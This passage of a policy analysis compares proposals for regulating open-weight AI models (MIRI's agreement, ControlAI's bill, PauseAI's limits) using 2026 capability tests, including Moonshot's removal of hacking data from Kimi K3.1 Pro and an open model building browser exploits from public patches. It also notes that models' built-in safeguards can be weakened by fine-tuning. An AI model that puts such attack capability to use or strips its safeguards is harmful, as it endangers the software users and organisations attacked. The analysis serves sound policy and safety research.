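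| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is longer on private tests, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, moved most of its index to private questions and answers in October, the open models' deficit grew from 3 points to 12, with K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The firm also changed the subjects it tests, so the private questions may not explain the whole increase. The gap had widened further by mid-November because of two newer closed models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 and that Anthropic's Claude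 Fable 5.2 ranked above it.

If a plan that exempts existing models took effect today, it would exempt models roughly as capable as the best closed models of three to ten months ago. This estimate excludes any stronger models that companies have not released.

### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. They used ExploitBench, which checks whether a model can build a complete attack from a known flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

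Moonshot then gave K3 much more post-training to produce K3.1 Pro, and ran a similar test of its own. In each task, the model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the finished program, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in it. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of these tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

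The second figure would have been higher if Moonshot had not intervened. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company saw hacking ability rise steadily during post-training. It traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the post-training tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it published, but kept ordinary programming. A version trained with both solved 90.5%.

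The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded 81% of the time. Much of the skill seems to come with being good at programming. The result is discouraging for ControlAI's UK bill, which would make the home secretary require developers to filter their data this way. The filtering also matters little to an attacker who can choose between models, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test.

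### Would MIRI reach the same judgement today?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI judged that running the models of the time didn't obviously bring superintelligence much closer. This didn't mean that open models were harmless, and they expected stronger models to need controls on use as well.

None of the tests above measures how much a model speeds up AI research. The nearest evidence comes from long programming tasks, where open models have come very close to closed ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a project in which the model built a simulator of human walking and trained a controller for it. When adjusting the reward failed to improve the arm movements, the model ran separate experiments on the simulator to find out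 why. After 167 rounds, the simulated person could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing almost at once.

This looks a lot like machine-learning research, though a walking controller is much simpler than a better language model. MIRI would at least need to revisit its judgement before anyone signed the agreement, and it would have little time to react if that judgement changed. If a closed model could do most of an AI researcher's job, an open one could probably do the same within a year unless developers stopped publishing, while treaties can take years to come into force.

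MIRI's agreement already limits use to some extent, because nobody could keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, and running a thousand copies of a model to do AI research takes a lot of chips. Even a single copy of K3.1 Pro would be slightly too large to load on 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each.

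That obstacle depends on the chip, however. NVIDIA's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen H200s could easily hold the model and would apparently still be within a limit based on computing capacity. Inside monitored facilities, inspectors would look for forbidden training and leave people free to run old models. If those models became useful for dangerous research, inspectors would also have to look at what people were asking them to do, which would intrude far more on users' privacy.

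### How better algorithms loosen a FLOP limit

A developer with better algorithms and data needs less computing for the same result. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, which makes the value of a fixed limit easy to calculate:

equivalent compute = actual compute × 3^years

After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what previously took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how much FLOP a developer would have needed at the start to match what each limit would allow later, if progress continued at that rate.

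| Years of progress | MIRI's limit for runs without approval | MIRI's ban | ControlAI's 2025 training licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^26 |

MIRI set its ban at a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. If training efficiency tripled in a year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding that limit. At that rate, in a little over four years they could train, without approval, models as capable as those the ban was originally meant to stop.

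K3.1 Pro gives an idea of what the second year might mean. The model uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, but if it was 15 trillion tokens, the pre-training took:

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

MIRI's ban would forbid that run today. Two years of threefold gains would bring something similar almost within the limit, but the developer would still have to match Moonshot's extensive post-training.

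The threefold rate is a rough average, and the result depends heavily on it. At tenfold a year, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a run of 10^24 from two years earlier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That suggests rapid progress, but it doesn't measure training efficiency, because developers also train small models on far more text than they used to. Training data per parameter in open models has grown about 3.1-fold a year since 2022. This extra training counts toward a FLOP limit but not toward a parameter limit, such as PauseAI's example of a billion.

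MIRI's research ban is meant to stop most of these gains. It would not affect methods discovered before it began, and Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit could by then be much more capable than those of 2025. They believe their proposal would have been technically sufficient if implemented when it was written, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

As AI improves, officials under MIRI's plan could lower the thresholds for new training runs, but that wouldn't restrict the use of models already on people's computers. The regulator in ControlAI's plan could change its licensing figures. The UK bill has no figure that could become outdated. PauseAI's score limit would restrict more developers as training improves, which is the opposite of the problem with a FLOP limit.

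### Do the exemptions leave too much free?

People who worry about open models stress that nobody can recall a model after its release. AISI describes this as a persistent and irreversible risk when the model has dangerous abilities.

The safeguards developers build into the weights are often poor. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attacks on software, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. The model did seem harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened safeguards while fine-tuning models for harmless reasons.

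Epoch AI has shown how useful an open model could be to criminals. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. The open model GLM-5.3 used such fixes for six releases to develop attacks on the versions people were still using. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and would have needed only one click from the victim.

One defense of the exemptions is that a ban on existing models would be very hard to enforce and would mainly deprive law-abiding users. This is a convincing reason to exempt models already in circulation, but it doesn't justify allowing new ones. Yet only PauseAI's plan has a rule that might require approval to publish an ordinary new model.

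The second reply is that open models arrive late enough for society to prepare. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The longest exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. During the gap, companies with access to the best closed models can look for flaws and fix them. AISI calls this window short, though, and measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

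Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't good evidence of safety, since thousands of people might download a model before anyone discovers that it is dangerous. This argument is sound, but it could justify stopping almost any release. A regulator would still need to say which abilities it was looking for and how likely they had to be before it would stop a release.

### Do the restrictions go too far?

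Many supporters of open models fear that restrictions would leave powerful AI in a few hands. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement creates some paths to authoritarian abuse, although they think the risk is smaller than it is on the present course. They also accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, cost industry money, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

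MIRI's exemption for old models would help with this problem less than it seems to. If the agreement took effect today, anyone could run K3.1 Pro, but only Anthropic and the customers it chose could use Claude Fable 5.2. Open developers usually close such gaps by training better models, and the agreement would forbid most of that training, so a lag of a few months could become permanent. MIRI could answer that a small permanent gap is much less dangerous than a race in which one company or government gets far ahead of everyone else. ControlAI's 2025 licences would let open developers keep catching up if they stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

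Critics also say restrictions would weaken defence against hackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Moonshot similarly argues that K3.1 Pro could check old code that rarely gets a security review. Defenders can also run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and its maker can't change or withdraw it.

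Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. He says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week. The Firefox experiment supports this, since the attacker needed only one unpatched user while the defenders had to update everyone. But Hugging Face's experience suggests the balance may differ for a large company with its own security team.

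This dispute matters more for some plans than others. MIRI's agreement would let Hugging Face keep using GLM-5.2 in the same way, provided it ran the model on few chips or in a monitored facility. The offences on hacking skills in ControlAI's UK bill could cause more trouble for British defenders who want to improve open models that search code for vulnerabilities, such as Cisco's Antares.

Critics also say no country can enforce these rules abroad. The best open models are now Chinese, so if the United States or Britain stopped its developers from publishing, people there could still download them. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned NVIDIA chips. If the accusation is true, even existing hardware controls did not stop the company from building a frontier-class model.

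Scher and colleagues largely agree with the critics about national bans. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody made others comply. By Raschka's measure, the first figure might now be closer to three months. MIRI proposes including China from the start and attracting other countries with security guarantees and access to AI, or pressuring them with sanctions. That meets the objection in principle, but it does little to defend the British and American bills, which would restrict developers at home before an agreement was in place.

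### Deciding by risk which models to release

Özcan and colleagues propose instead basing the decision to publish a model on its assessed risk. A developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that the dangers were manageable. Other models could remain closed or go to a limited group of users. AI safety institutes and outside experts would help define the risks and test the models.

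The authors would not treat all open models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, they note, some were about 400 times larger than others. A regulator could let anyone publish a small model without tests, require an independent assessment for one like GLM-5.2, and give only approved researchers access to a model that failed. (These levels are an illustration of the idea, not the authors' own scheme.)

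At present, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI encourages developers to build in safeguards before publishing a model, because they can do little afterwards. According to The Next Web, a voluntary American framework for reviewing closed models so far doesn't cover open ones.

Moonshot already follows a looser rule. It doesn't want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, as Maier reports. This spares Moonshot from deciding how much ability is too much. But the rule sets no upper limit on how dangerous open models can become, as long as closed models reach the same level first. A rule based on demonstrated safety would set a limit, and K3.1 Pro might well have failed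 it.

Tiered release would fit well with most of the plans. It applies when a model is published, the last moment when anyone can control all the copies, and better algorithms wouldn't weaken it as they weaken a FLOP limit. It couldn't replace the plans' other rules, because a company could still build superintelligence without publishing it.

The tests would be hard to get right. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate what open models can do, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them, and users will have years to try. The computing is affordable, though, at an estimated $46 for one run of the 32-step attack with GLM-5.2. An exemption for small models would also need regular review if they catch up with the frontier within a year, as Epoch AI found. And the system would have to include Chinese developers, whose models it would most need to assess.
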